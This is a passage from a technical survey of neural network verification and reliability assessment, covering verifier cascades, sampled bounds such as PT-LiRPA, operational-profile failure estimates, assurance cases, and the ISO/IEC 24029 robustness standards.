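Ladner and colleagues describe several attempts in the competition at more realistic specifications. One of these, MetaRoom, concerns a camera moving through a room. Its designers use a three-dimensional scan to calculate how much each pixel can vary as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre along one axis. Covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 regions of this size, for a single scene and viewing direction. The specification also lets every pixel vary independently within its range, so it includes pictures that no camera position could produce. These extra pictures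 make the property harder to prove without covering any more real movement.

Another benchmark uses a generative network trained to distort handwritten digits by slanting them. The verifier analyses the generator and the classifier as one network. The input region is a ball in the generator's latent space, the set of numbers that control the distortion. A proof covers every image the generator produces from that ball. It does not show that the generator can produce every slant found in real handwriting, or that it represents any other kind of change. Comparing generated images with real ones can support those claims, but reintroduces the uncertainty of sampling.

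safeNLP does something similar for text. Its designers reword a sentence in many ways, convert each version into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The classifier must give the same label throughout the box. Other rewordings with the same meaning may fall outside it, so a proof may not cover them. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be genuine for the classifier but impossible to trigger with any text.

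### Probabilities for the wrong inputs

The running example's failure probability of 9/64 for t = 1.5 holds only if inputs are spread evenly over the square. In use, every input fails if x1 is always between 0.8 and 1, and no input fails if x1 is always negative.

Random noise on images is a particularly poor substitute for real variation. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes independently by a random amount of up to 8 steps in either direction. The changes almost cancel out, and the image's average brightness typically moves by less than a tenth of a step. A one-step increase in average brightness is about 12 standard deviations from the mean, so these random tests will practically never produce it. A network could fail whenever sunlight brightens the scene and still have an excellent bound under independent noise. Sampling from real driving or flying conditions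 avoids this problem as long as the conditions stay the same.

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which votes over noisy copies of the input, and not to the original network. Suppose a fault makes the network in the running example output "high" throughout a disc of radius 0.05 around the centre of the square, where the correct answer is "low". Noise with σ = 0.5 added at the centre lands in that disc only 0.5% of the time, so the vote hardly changes. The smoothed classifier still has a certificate for "low" within a radius of about 0.67, although the original network is wrong at the centre. If engineers deploy the original network because it is faster, the certificate does not apply to the system they are running.

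## How can the methods be combined in one analysis?

Exact search can both prove and refute a property, but it is much slower than gradient attacks, which can only refute, and relaxations without splits, which can only prove. Engineers therefore usually run the two faster methods first and use exact search only for the properties that are still undecided.

### The cascade and its cost

In the running example, the attack disproves every requirement with t below 2 and the triangle relaxation proves every one with t of 3 or more, so only values of t from 2 up to 3 need branch and bound.

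The same sequence works for a long list of properties. The figures in this table are invented and assume that exact search takes ten minutes on any property.

| Stage | Properties entering | Outcome | Time per property | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 200 refuted | 1 s | 1,000 s |
| Relaxation | 800 | 600 proved | 1 s | 800 s |
| Exact search | 200 | all decided | 600 s | 120,000 s |

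The total is 121,800 seconds, or about 34 hours. Exact search on all 1,000 properties would take 600,000 seconds, or nearly seven days. At these running times, a one-second stage saves time overall if it settles more than one property in 600. The order of the attack and the relaxation hardly matters, because no property can be both refuted and proved. Running the relaxation first would save 400 seconds, but exact search takes more than 98% of the time either way.

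Combining the methods this way doesn't make any verdict less reliable, as long as each tool works correctly. But if a faulty relaxation marks a false property as proved, that property is removed from the list and exact search never examines it.

SuperSimple, the 2026 competition baseline, uses this cascade without exact search. It settled about half as many problems as α,β-CROWN. Competition problems are harder than most, so the quick stages may settle a larger share of other problems.

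### Predicting stress in aircraft parts

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, measured the saving on networks developed at Airbus. Maintenance programmes often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had a similar history, and plan for the worst case. To tailor maintenance to each aircraft, engineers need to know the stresses its flights have caused. Simulating these stresses is slow, but a network can approximate the results quickly. The prototypes take 216 loads and predict 81 stresses, using two hidden layers of 165 neurons.

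The property is a form of local robustness for numerical outputs. Each load may change by up to 5%. If the original prediction for a stress is f, the new prediction may differ from it by at most

- 1, if |f| ≤ 10
- 0.05|f|, if |f| > 10

The researchers call this property the "bow tie" after its shape on a graph. A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs comply. The permitted change drops from 1 to 0.5 when a prediction passes 10, which may help explain why most counterexamples involved predictions above 10.

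Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling random inputs around each test point. The new sequence starts with PGD, which searches for inputs that raise each output and then for inputs that lower it. If PGD finds no instability at a point, CROWN attempts to prove that the point is stable. A mixed-integer verifier checks the points that CROWN can't prove stable. The table gives the time for 1,000 test points on two networks, one trained for 2 passes through the data and the other for 500.

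| Methods | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer verifier alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| CROWN, then mixed-integer verifier | 267 s | 827 s |
| PGD, then mixed-integer verifier | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| All three | 16.6 s | 320 s |

The full sequence was 16 times faster than the mixed-integer verifier alone on one network and 3.4 times faster on the other. On the lightly trained network, nearly all the gain came from PGD, which found counterexamples for 442 points. CROWN added little there because the mixed-integer verifier computes its own bounds before calling the solver.

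The invented example exaggerates the saving, because points that are easy for the quick methods tend to be easy for exact search too. On the network trained for longer, PGD and CROWN settled 977 of the 1,000 points in about 13 seconds. The mixed-integer verifier took 307 seconds on the other 23, or about 13 seconds each, compared with an average of about one second per point when it handled all 1,000.

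Exact search proved all the remaining points stable, so the PGD attack had missed no violation on either network. Ducoffe and colleagues expect this to change as they make the networks more stable, because counterexamples will become harder to find and proofs will take longer.

### From simulation to exact sets

NNV, the tool based on star sets, first runs simulations, then analyses the network at several levels of precision, from rough approximations to exact star sets. Its developers choose the starting level for each benchmark.

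In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared three levels on 20 problems about Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 15 minutes each.

| Method | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Timed out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough approximation | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
| Tighter approximation | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| Exact star sets | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58 s |

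The average time for exact star sets must leave out the timeouts, since nine 15-minute runs alone would raise it above 400 seconds. Exact analysis is complete in theory, but within the time limit it proved fewer properties than the tighter approximation. An approximate stage can therefore prove properties that exact analysis would not finish checking in time.

An extra stage can also waste time. Here the rough approximation would take 6 seconds on the 20 problems but save only about 2 seconds, because the tighter one would still have to run on 17 of them. On a reinforcement-learning benchmark, the rough approximation settled 46 of 50 problems, which would save more time than it took. This supports choosing the starting level separately for each benchmark.

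NNV can use conformal prediction for networks too large for star sets. Tumlin and colleagues tried this on three properties of TinyYOLO, an object-detection network. NNV first searches at random for a counterexample. It then trains a simpler model to imitate the network, measures the model's errors on 9,230 random inputs, and enlarges the model's output set to allow for them. With the allowance set at the second-largest error, 9,230 is the fewest inputs that give 99.9% confidence that the enlarged set contains the network's outputs for at least 99.9% of future inputs.

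All three properties passed, each taking about two minutes. NNV returns "unsat" for these results, as it does for proofs, even though up to 0.1% of inputs may give outputs outside the set.

### Sampled bounds inside a verifier

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) puts sampling inside the verifier. A relaxation needs a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's sum, and these limits become looser from layer to layer. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, replaces them with the lowest and highest sums observed on random inputs from the region, usually 350,000 of them. It then widens these limits by a small margin. The verifier computes its bounds and splits the problem as usual.

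Suppose the sampled sums in the running example run from −1.8 to 1.8 instead of −2 to 2. Without a margin, the upper side of each triangle becomes h ≤ s/2 + 0.9, and the bound on y falls from 3 to 2.8. The new bound happens to be true, but the triangles used to derive it are wrong, because at (1, 1) the first neuron outputs 2 and its triangle allows at most 1.9. In a larger network, a neuron may be active only in a small corner that no sample reaches. The verifier would then treat it as always inactive and could report a property as proved even though it fails in that corner.

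The margin is meant to prevent this. It comes from extreme value theory, which uses the spacing of the most extreme samples to estimate how far beyond them the true extreme lies. The theory assumes that values become rarer in a regular pattern towards the extreme. If no sample hits a narrow peak, the peak does not affect the spacing, so the margin does not account for it. In a toy example with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues found that sampling alone slightly underestimated the largest output even with the margin. They give this as a reason to combine the sampled limits with a relaxation, which adds some slack.

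They added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on four competition benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Undecided with PT-LiRPA | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, Property 3 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Lattice networks, two inputs | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, smooth distortions | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

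PT-LiRPA declared safe all eight properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide. The experiment cannot show whether those verdicts are right, because α,β-CROWN gave no verdicts to compare them with. On the other problems, the two versions gave the same numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Much of the time saved came from avoiding timeouts, which accounted for about 1,200 of the 1,430 seconds saved on TinyImageNet.

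The stated confidence is at least 99%. Marzari and colleagues say the method gives up 0.01% of confidence, but a 99% guarantee allows a 1% chance of error. The true confidence could be below 99%, because their formula adds up the chance of error over all the neurons only once, while the algorithm draws new samples for every part of the region that it splits off. If each round of sampling has up to a 1% chance of error, the total over 100 parts can reach 100%, which leaves no guarantee.

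### Using a failed proof to choose the next split

A verifier can also use failed attempts as a guide without relying on them in the proof. The point where an attack gave up might seem a good guide to the next split. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, reject this idea, because a failed attack returns an input that satisfies the property and so does not show where the relaxation is too loose. Their method, DRG-BaB, starts from the failed bound instead:

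1. Find the input at which the linear bound on the margin is lowest. For a box this is a corner, which follows from the signs of the coefficients.
2. Run the network on that input. If the output violates the property, the input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If it does not, the violation exists only in the relaxation. For each neuron whose upper line the bound uses, measure how far that line lies above the neuron's true output at this input, and multiply the gap by the neuron's weight in the bound.
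4. Split the neuron with the highest score.

The score ignores errors in the lower lines, because α-CROWN can already reduce those by adjusting the slopes.

In the running example with t = 2.5, the relaxation gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which reaches its maximum of 3 along the right-hand edge. At the corner (1, −1) the true output is 2, so the apparent violation is false. The first neuron's sum there is 0 but its triangle allows an output of 1, while the second neuron's triangle is exact, so DRG-BaB splits the first neuron. When that neuron is on, the new bound is highest at (1, 1), where the second neuron's triangle is too high by 1. Splitting the second neuron completes the proof.

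The two neurons in this example are equally good choices for the first split. In a larger network, the neuron with the widest range may be the wrong one to split. Li and colleagues compare one neuron whose sum runs from −2 to 18 with another whose sum runs from −4 to 4. When the sums are 8 and 0, the wide neuron's upper line is too high by 1 and the narrow neuron's is too high by 2. If both neurons have the same weight, splitting the narrow one removes more of the error.

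The table gives the average number of branches and the average time for DRG-BaB, BaBSR and a lookahead method. BaBSR is an established rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound, while the lookahead method simulates candidate splits.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
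| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 911; 8.5 s | 996; 9.6 s | 651; 8.4 s |

DRG-BaB had a shorter average time than BaBSR on two networks and a longer one on the other two, and lookahead was faster on average than DRG-BaB on three of the four. A few hard problems dominate these averages. On the wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of problems, even though its average time was longer.

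Unlike PT-LiRPA, DRG-BaB still produces a proof. A bad split wastes time but cannot make the result false, because the verifier computes a sound bound for every part.

Samples can also be used to test the verifier. The competition tool ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks the results against its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a fault in the verifier. The check can miss faults that the samples don't expose, and ACT still received penalties in the competition.

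### Repairing the network between checks

All of these combinations analyse a network that stays the same. FOCETA, a research project funded by the European Union, combined analysis with repair. Bensalem and colleagues describe its loop:

1. Falsification searches for inputs on which the network makes a wrong decision.
2. Explanation methods look for decisions whose apparent reasons conflict with human perception, such as recognising a road sign by the trees behind it. Developers can use them to explain failures, and can turn inconsistent explanations into new tests.
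3. If either search finds an error, developers create new data or retrain the network, then start again.
4. Formal verification begins only when neither search finds an error.

It makes sense to do formal verification last, because a proof no longer applies once the network's weights change. After deployment, developers analyse recorded data to estimate the chance of failure over a period such as the next hour. Monitors also detect unfamiliar situations, which developers can add to the training data.

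Repeated repair also weakens the evidence from attacks. If developers retrain a network on the counterexamples that PGD finds, PGD may stop finding any even though others remain, as in the SoundnessBench networks.

Repair can also slow the cascade. Suppose retraining removes all 200 violations in the invented example, but the relaxation can prove only half of the repaired properties. Exact search must then decide 300 properties instead of 200, and the total time rises from 121,800 to 182,000 seconds. Certified training can limit this increase because it keeps the bounds tight.

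### Reporting mixed results

When an analysis combines proofs with sampling, its summary has to distinguish proven results from sampled ones. Tumlin and colleagues' rule for NNV is that if any step uses conformal prediction, the verdict is probabilistic and has that step's coverage and confidence. The same principle applies to PT-LiRPA, even though most of its calculation is formal.

Suppose that in the invented example exact search has a time limit. Of its 200 properties it proves 150, refutes 10 and leaves 40 undecided. The engineer then tests those 40 on random inputs and obtains a useful bound for 30. A clear report would list the results like this:

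| Result | Properties | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 210 | The attached input violates the property |
| Proved | 750 | Every input in the region complies |
| Sampled | 30 | At least 99.9% of inputs comply, with 99.9% confidence, if inputs are spread evenly over the region |
| Undecided | 10 | None |

Reporting "780 properties verified" would hide the difference between the 750 proofs and the 30 sampled results. An attacker might still find a violation of any of those 30. The confidence level also applies to each property separately, so the chance that at least one of the 30 bounds is false could be as high as 3%.

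Competition results do not make this distinction, as the totals for SobolBox and NNV showed.

### Choosing properties that are easy to verify

An engineer can raise the share of proved properties without improving the network by choosing easier properties. If outputs above 1.5 are dangerous in the running example, the quick proof that y is at most 3 does not rule them out. Reducing the perturbation radius also makes a property easier to prove. Any correct decision that is not exactly on a boundary is robust within some radius, but that radius may be smaller than the sensor noise.

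Loosening a requirement can be legitimate. Airbus's structural experts helped to set the tolerances in the bow-tie property, and after about 44% of the test points had failed, Ducoffe and colleagues suggested investigating looser ones. A 7% tolerance would be a better requirement than 5% if the experts found that a 7% change in predicted stress would not affect any maintenance decision. But if the tolerance is loosened only so that more points pass, the higher pass rate is not new evidence of safety.

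Competitions have a similar problem, because the competing teams also vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark counts towards the main ranking only if at least half of the teams vote for it. In 2026, six benchmarks fell short, according to Ladner and colleagues. Four of them used only the new version of VNN-LIB, which can express properties that the old version cannot. Only six tools appear in the ranking for these six benchmarks. The main ranking therefore measures how tools perform on problems that many teams chose, which may not be the problems a safety engineer most needs to solve.

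Engineers can guard against this bias by fixing the properties, including every radius and tolerance, before running any tool. They should then report all results, including the undecided ones, and give a reason for any requirement they change later.

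## How do results about small regions become a claim about a whole system?

Each result about a neural network concerns one region of its inputs, and some regions come up far more often in use than others. An engineer who has proved 750 properties, refuted 210 and sampled 30 therefore still does not know how often the network will fail in use. Calculating a single failure probability requires weighting each region's result by how often that region comes up. Getting from that probability to the risk posed by the vehicle or machine that contains the network requires a further argument.

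### Weighting regions by use

Counting faulty regions can mislead, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

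Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into m small cells and write the failure probability as

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the share of inputs in use that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the network misclassifies an input from that cell.

In the running example with t = 1.5, three vertical strips can serve as cells. No inputs fail where x1 is below 0.5, one in eight fails where x1 is between 0.5 and 0.75, and all fail above 0.75. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the strips contain 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 of them. Multiplying each strip's failure rate by its share of inputs and adding the results gives 9/64, or about 14%, as before. If the shares are instead 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the same network fails 3% of the time.

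### The four steps

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to images and vehicles. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough to have one correct label each.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use.
3. Estimate the chance of misclassification in each cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

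The first step divides the input space into small cells and relies on a gap between classes. In the image datasets that researchers have examined, images with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is usually three to seven times the radius common in robustness studies. A cell smaller than r should therefore have a single correct label. For a test problem with two inputs between 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues estimated r as 0.004013 and used 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. If more data lower the estimate of r, the cells must shrink too.

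For the second step, the method uses kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each recorded input and adds up the bumps. Multiplying the height of the resulting curve at a cell's centre by the cell's area gives the cell's share of use. The recorded inputs need no labels, but they must represent actual use. Training data often do not, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for every class, however rare the class is in practice.

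The third step needs the correct label for each cell, which comes from labelled data in that cell. If those data have different labels, the method assumes that the network always fails there. If a cell has no data, the method uses the label the network gives most often in that cell. This is a serious weakness, because an empty cell in which the network is always wrong then counts as free of errors.

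Engineers can estimate the error in a cell by sampling, or by multilevel splitting if errors are rare. They can also bound it with a verifier. If the verifier proves the network correct on 80% of the cell, and inputs are spread evenly within the cell, the error is at most 20%. Both papers misstate this rule by setting the error equal to the proven share.

### A worked example

Suppose the cells form three groups. A verifier has proved the network correct on the first. Random tests on the other two found no failures, which gives an upper bound on the probability of failure in each group, and each bound holds with 99% confidence.

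| Cells | Share of use | Evidence | Bound on failures | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | Proof | 0 | 0 |
| Less common | 0.25 | 4,603 tests | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 44 tests | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.00525 |

About 95% of the total comes from the least used group. Another 415 tests in that group with no failures would reduce the total to 0.00075, whereas no amount of testing in the middle group could bring it below 0.005.

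Each bound has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 98% confidence, even if the two sets of tests are related. With 1,000 sampled groups, each bound would need 99.998% confidence to give 98% overall, which takes about 2.3 times as many tests per group as 99% does. The share of use that falls in each group is also an estimate. If these estimates together have a 1% chance of error, the overall confidence falls to 97%.

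Without the proof, a tester would need 744 random tests from the whole profile, with no failures, to support the same total of 0.00525 with 98% confidence. The proof reduces this to 222 tests, because the tester only needs to test the other 30% of use. The separate bounds in the table took far more tests, but they show where the remaining risk lies.

Zhao and colleagues instead treat the errors in the cell estimates as independent, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. On the two-input problem, this gives an upper bound of 0.4899% with 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Errors with a common cause, such as unrepresentative data, do not cancel, and Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify.

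### Comparison with test accuracy

Images have far too many cells to check. Dong and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They estimate how often images from different parts of the compressed space occur in use, rebuild the images, and measure errors in small regions around a random selection of them. They then weight each region by its estimated frequency. If every recorded image is equally likely to be selected, this counts frequency twice, because common conditions already supply more of the images. A condition that makes up 10% of use could get a weight of about 1%.

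The table compares the estimates with ordinary test error. The first three rows are from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest are from Dong and colleagues.

| Data and training | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Two inputs, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Two inputs, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits, standard training | 2.35% | 0.05% |
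| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates in the first three rows to the robustness of the networks. But if the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, the test error directly estimates the failure probability. An upper bound of 0.83% is then hard to believe for a network that got 8% of its test points wrong. The labelling of empty cells is a more likely cause, because the gap between the estimate and the test error is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data.

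On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. The estimate includes noise added to each image, so it is a better guide than test error only if such noise occurs in use. Zhao warns that an assessor must not count this kind of variation again if the recorded inputs already include it.

The digit result also depends heavily on how the method is applied. The original version estimated 3.65% for a digit network with the same training and test errors, which is 77 times the later figure for standard training.

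### Two vehicles

Dong and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that must recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. They collected the training images in a larger simulated pool. The autoencoder compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to eight. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but it also lowered mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 91.7% to 85.4% on test images.

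A second study used a physical ground robot that recognises five signs. Adversarial training reduced its recognition score from 98.8% to 80.1% overall, and from 99% to 52% for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable.

In both studies the estimates stabilised as the number of sampled regions grew, but this does not rule out bias. Dong and colleagues plot the failure probabilities without stating values, so the studies show more about the effect of training than about how reliable either vehicle is. In a third study, the method's results agreed with those from 100,000 plain random samples, but the system was a decision tree with only 11 inputs, which helps hospitals assess cancer patients with COVID-19.

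The researchers identify several weak points in their own approach. Data are sparse in a space with many dimensions, which makes it hard to estimate how the system will be used. Correct labels are hard to obtain automatically, nobody knows exactly how inputs vary within a cell, and a limited budget covers only a small sample of cells.

### From a vehicle target to a network target

Dong and colleagues use a hazard and operability study to trace how a misclassification could lead to a collision. Experts take each flow of data in the vehicle and ask what would happen if it were late, missing or wrong. For example, a wrong label from the object detector could bring the vehicle too close to a pipe, leading to a collision if nothing else prevents it. Acoustic guidance is one possible safeguard.

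A fault tree then connects causes to the hazard through logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its causes, while an AND gate needs all of them. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance in at most one of 10,000 encounters with an object. This happens if the propulsion fails, which has a probability of 0.00002, or if the network mislabels the object and the sonar also misses it. The second route can therefore have a probability of at most 0.00008. If the sonar misses 1% of objects, the network can mislabel up to 0.8% of them, so the bound of 0.525% from the worked example is low enough.

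The sonar's 1% miss rate has to hold for the objects that the network mislabels. If unusual shapes confuse both the network and the sonar, and the sonar misses 10% of those mislabelled objects, the network's limit drops to 0.08% and the bound is no longer good enough.

The units must also match. The vehicle's target is per encounter, but a camera takes many nearly identical pictures of the same object, so Dong and colleagues count only the first picture of each object. They suggest basing the target on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but note that data on it may be lacking.

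### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links this evidence to a claim about the system's safety. Dong and colleagues start with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, which is too vague to check, so they replace it with the claim that the vehicle meets a list of safety requirements. They must justify in a side-claim why meeting the list is enough. They then divide the requirements among the components, making further claims until each claim rests on evidence, such as a bound on the network's failure probability.

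The cell method assumes, among other things, that the recorded data represent actual use and that each cell has a single correct label. These assumptions become side-claims that need their own support. If either turns out to be false, engineers can trace which higher claims depend on it.

Writing the argument out also shows where evidence is missing. An object detector has to label an object, locate it, notice it in time and keep track of it. Dong and colleagues develop the argument only for labelling, so even a perfect labelling result would leave the other three functions without evidence.

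### A statistical guarantee with a monitor

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for learned components. Conditions vary in ways that nobody has specified, and people disagree about the correct label of some images, so even the best possible classifier would make errors. Verification also scales badly. Engineers can argue that some conventional programs may have no faults at all, but attacks expose failures in learned components too easily for them to make the same argument there.

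Proof is still possible for some functions with few inputs and fixed limits. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace divides the input space of such a function into regions and uses abstract interpretation to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each. Where a proof fails, the method generates more data and splits the region further. If every region has a proof, every λᵢ is zero, so the total is zero under any operational profile.

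For systems where this is impossible, Bensalem and colleagues propose two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, including how its components affect one another. They then analyse the learned component separately and seek a guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that its error probability is at most ε. If its failures are unrelated to those of other components, one overall error rate is enough for the system analysis. If they are related, as with the camera and the sonar, the analysis needs guarantees for individual inputs.

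A monitor runs beside the network because the network alone is unlikely to be safe enough. The monitor groups records of earlier decisions into boxes and compares the network's internal activity on each new input with them. It accepts a decision that falls in a box of correct decisions and rejects one that falls in a box of errors. One guarantee bounds the error within a box, and another concerns how many future inputs the monitor can judge with confidence.

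Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two guarantees to future work, but a simple version follows from adding the chances that each guarantee is wrong. Suppose fresh tests show, with 99% confidence each, that at most 0.1% of accepted decisions are wrong and that the monitor accepts at least 95% of decisions. Then, with at least 98% confidence, undetected errors affect at most 0.1% of inputs, and the vehicle needs a safe fallback for at most 5%.

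### When the profile is unknown or changes

The main objection to all these totals is that nobody knows the operational profile exactly and that it changes. In the worked example, if the rare group grows from 5% to 10% of use and the proved group shrinks by the same amount, the bound rises from 0.525% to 1.025%, which exceeds the fault tree's limit of 0.8%.

Engineers can at least include uncertainty about the profile in the calculation. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses teams of language-model agents, uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which treats prior opinion as a few extra log entries that could belong to any group. If 5 of 100 logged inputs are rare and there are two extra entries, the expected share of rare inputs lies between 5/102 and 7/102. The upper end, 6.9%, gives a total of 0.71%, which is still acceptable. But the 95% upper confidence bound on the share from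 the same log is about 10%, which is too high. With 50 rare inputs out of 1,000, the bound falls to about 6.3%, which is low enough.

Monitoring can detect later changes. If the rare group's share doubles, 1,000 inputs will contain about 100 rare ones instead of 50, far more than the usual variation of about seven either way. By then the bound allows for about ten failures. Engineers can put the new shares into the sum without repeating any tests, as long as inputs within each group have not changed. With plain random testing, a new profile requires new tests or at least a reweighting of old ones. A new condition has no bound, so a cautious engineer would assume that every such input fails. If such inputs made up 1% of use, these assumed failures alone would exceed the limit.

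Conservative Bayesian inference deals with a different gap, weak prior knowledge of the failure probability. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001 and wants 95% confidence that it is at most 0.001. The worst case puts the remaining 10% just above 0.001. After n tests without failure, the probability that the network is unacceptable is then

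0.1 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This falls below 5% after 830 tests, whereas the zero-failure formula, which uses no prior belief, requires 2,995. The lower number of tests relies on the initial 90% being justified.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that this approach can still be too optimistic if the records lack detail. They consider a vehicle's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records a failure but not its type, further trouble-free operation can restore the assessor's confidence, but if it identifies the failure as a needless intervention, confidence can fall to zero permanently. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might almost never fail that way. More detailed data therefore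 justify less confidence, unless the assessor can argue that even a good monitor has some minimum rate of each type of failure.

Even recording the type is difficult, because if the vehicle brakes and no accident follows, engineers have to work out what would have happened without braking. The method also assumes a stable profile and fixed software, so Salako and Muhammad apply it to one narrow set of conditions at a time, such as dry urban roads by day within a small range of speeds. The method therefore complements monitoring but cannot replace it.

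Operators can also limit exposure while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a staged deployment in which safe operation so far supports a prediction for a limited period ahead. They also cite work that reuses evidence from before a software change, which requires grounds for believing that the change improved the system or at least did not make it worse.

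Zhao recommends that every claim include the system version, the conditions of use and the changes that require a new assessment. In the worked example, the claim could be that the 0.8% limit holds until the rare group reaches 7.75% of use, as long as the middle group's share does not grow.

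## What do standards and aviation regulators ask for?

A developer also has to convince people outside the company that its claims about a network are true, and for an aircraft those people include a regulator. International standards describe how to use each family of methods, but the European and US aviation authorities are still deciding what evidence to accept. Neither authority approves a system on a formal proof or a statistical bound alone.

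### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have divided their series on neural network robustness by method. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of the techniques. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, and Part 3 will cover statistical methods. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed Part 3 as under development, although voting on the draft had closed.

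In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) require developers to define the network's domain, the set of inputs it is meant to handle, using clear attributes. For a system that captures faces, these could include a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels. Developers must state which inputs and outputs a robustness requirement covers and what property they expect. The property must hold on the whole stated domain, not just on a test set. Developers may compare two networks only if they perform the same task and the requirement has the same domain and objective. That rules out comparing one network's certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 with another's at 8/255.

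The draft of Part 3 by ISO/IEC (2025) also requires a defined domain, and it requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. When they estimate a failure probability, the threshold is a "critical probability", and the network counts as robust if its probability of violating the property is below this threshold.

But the draft's decision rule does not include a confidence level. Suppose the critical probability is 1%. A clean run of 100 random tests gives an estimated failure probability of zero, which looks like a pass, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 3%. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 clean tests. It is safer to compare the critical probability with the bound than with the estimate.

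According to the draft, some statistical methods are suitable only for comparing models. One of them uses extreme value theory to estimate how steeply the output can change, then uses that to estimate the smallest disturbance that could alter a decision. This restriction is sensible because the estimate can miss a small region where the output changes more steeply.

Deployment can change a network's numerical precision or the order of its calculations, and so invalidate earlier results. The draft recommends, but does not require, using statistical methods to check that the network still meets its thresholds afterwards. It does require developers to regularly collect representative data during operation and apply the same thresholds again.

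### Can sampling explore the whole input space?

The draft contrasts formal methods, which can be sound, with statistical approaches that "are not sound but can explore the entire input space". The claim about exploration is true only in the sense that a random sample can land anywhere the distribution allows, and the samples need not cover the space. In the running example with t = 1.98, 100 uniform random draws miss the failing strip about 60% of the time, although each draw could land anywhere in it. For a CIFAR-10 image, splitting the range of each of the 3,072 numbers into a dark half and a light half gives more than 10^924 combinations, and a billion samples would reach at most a billion of them.

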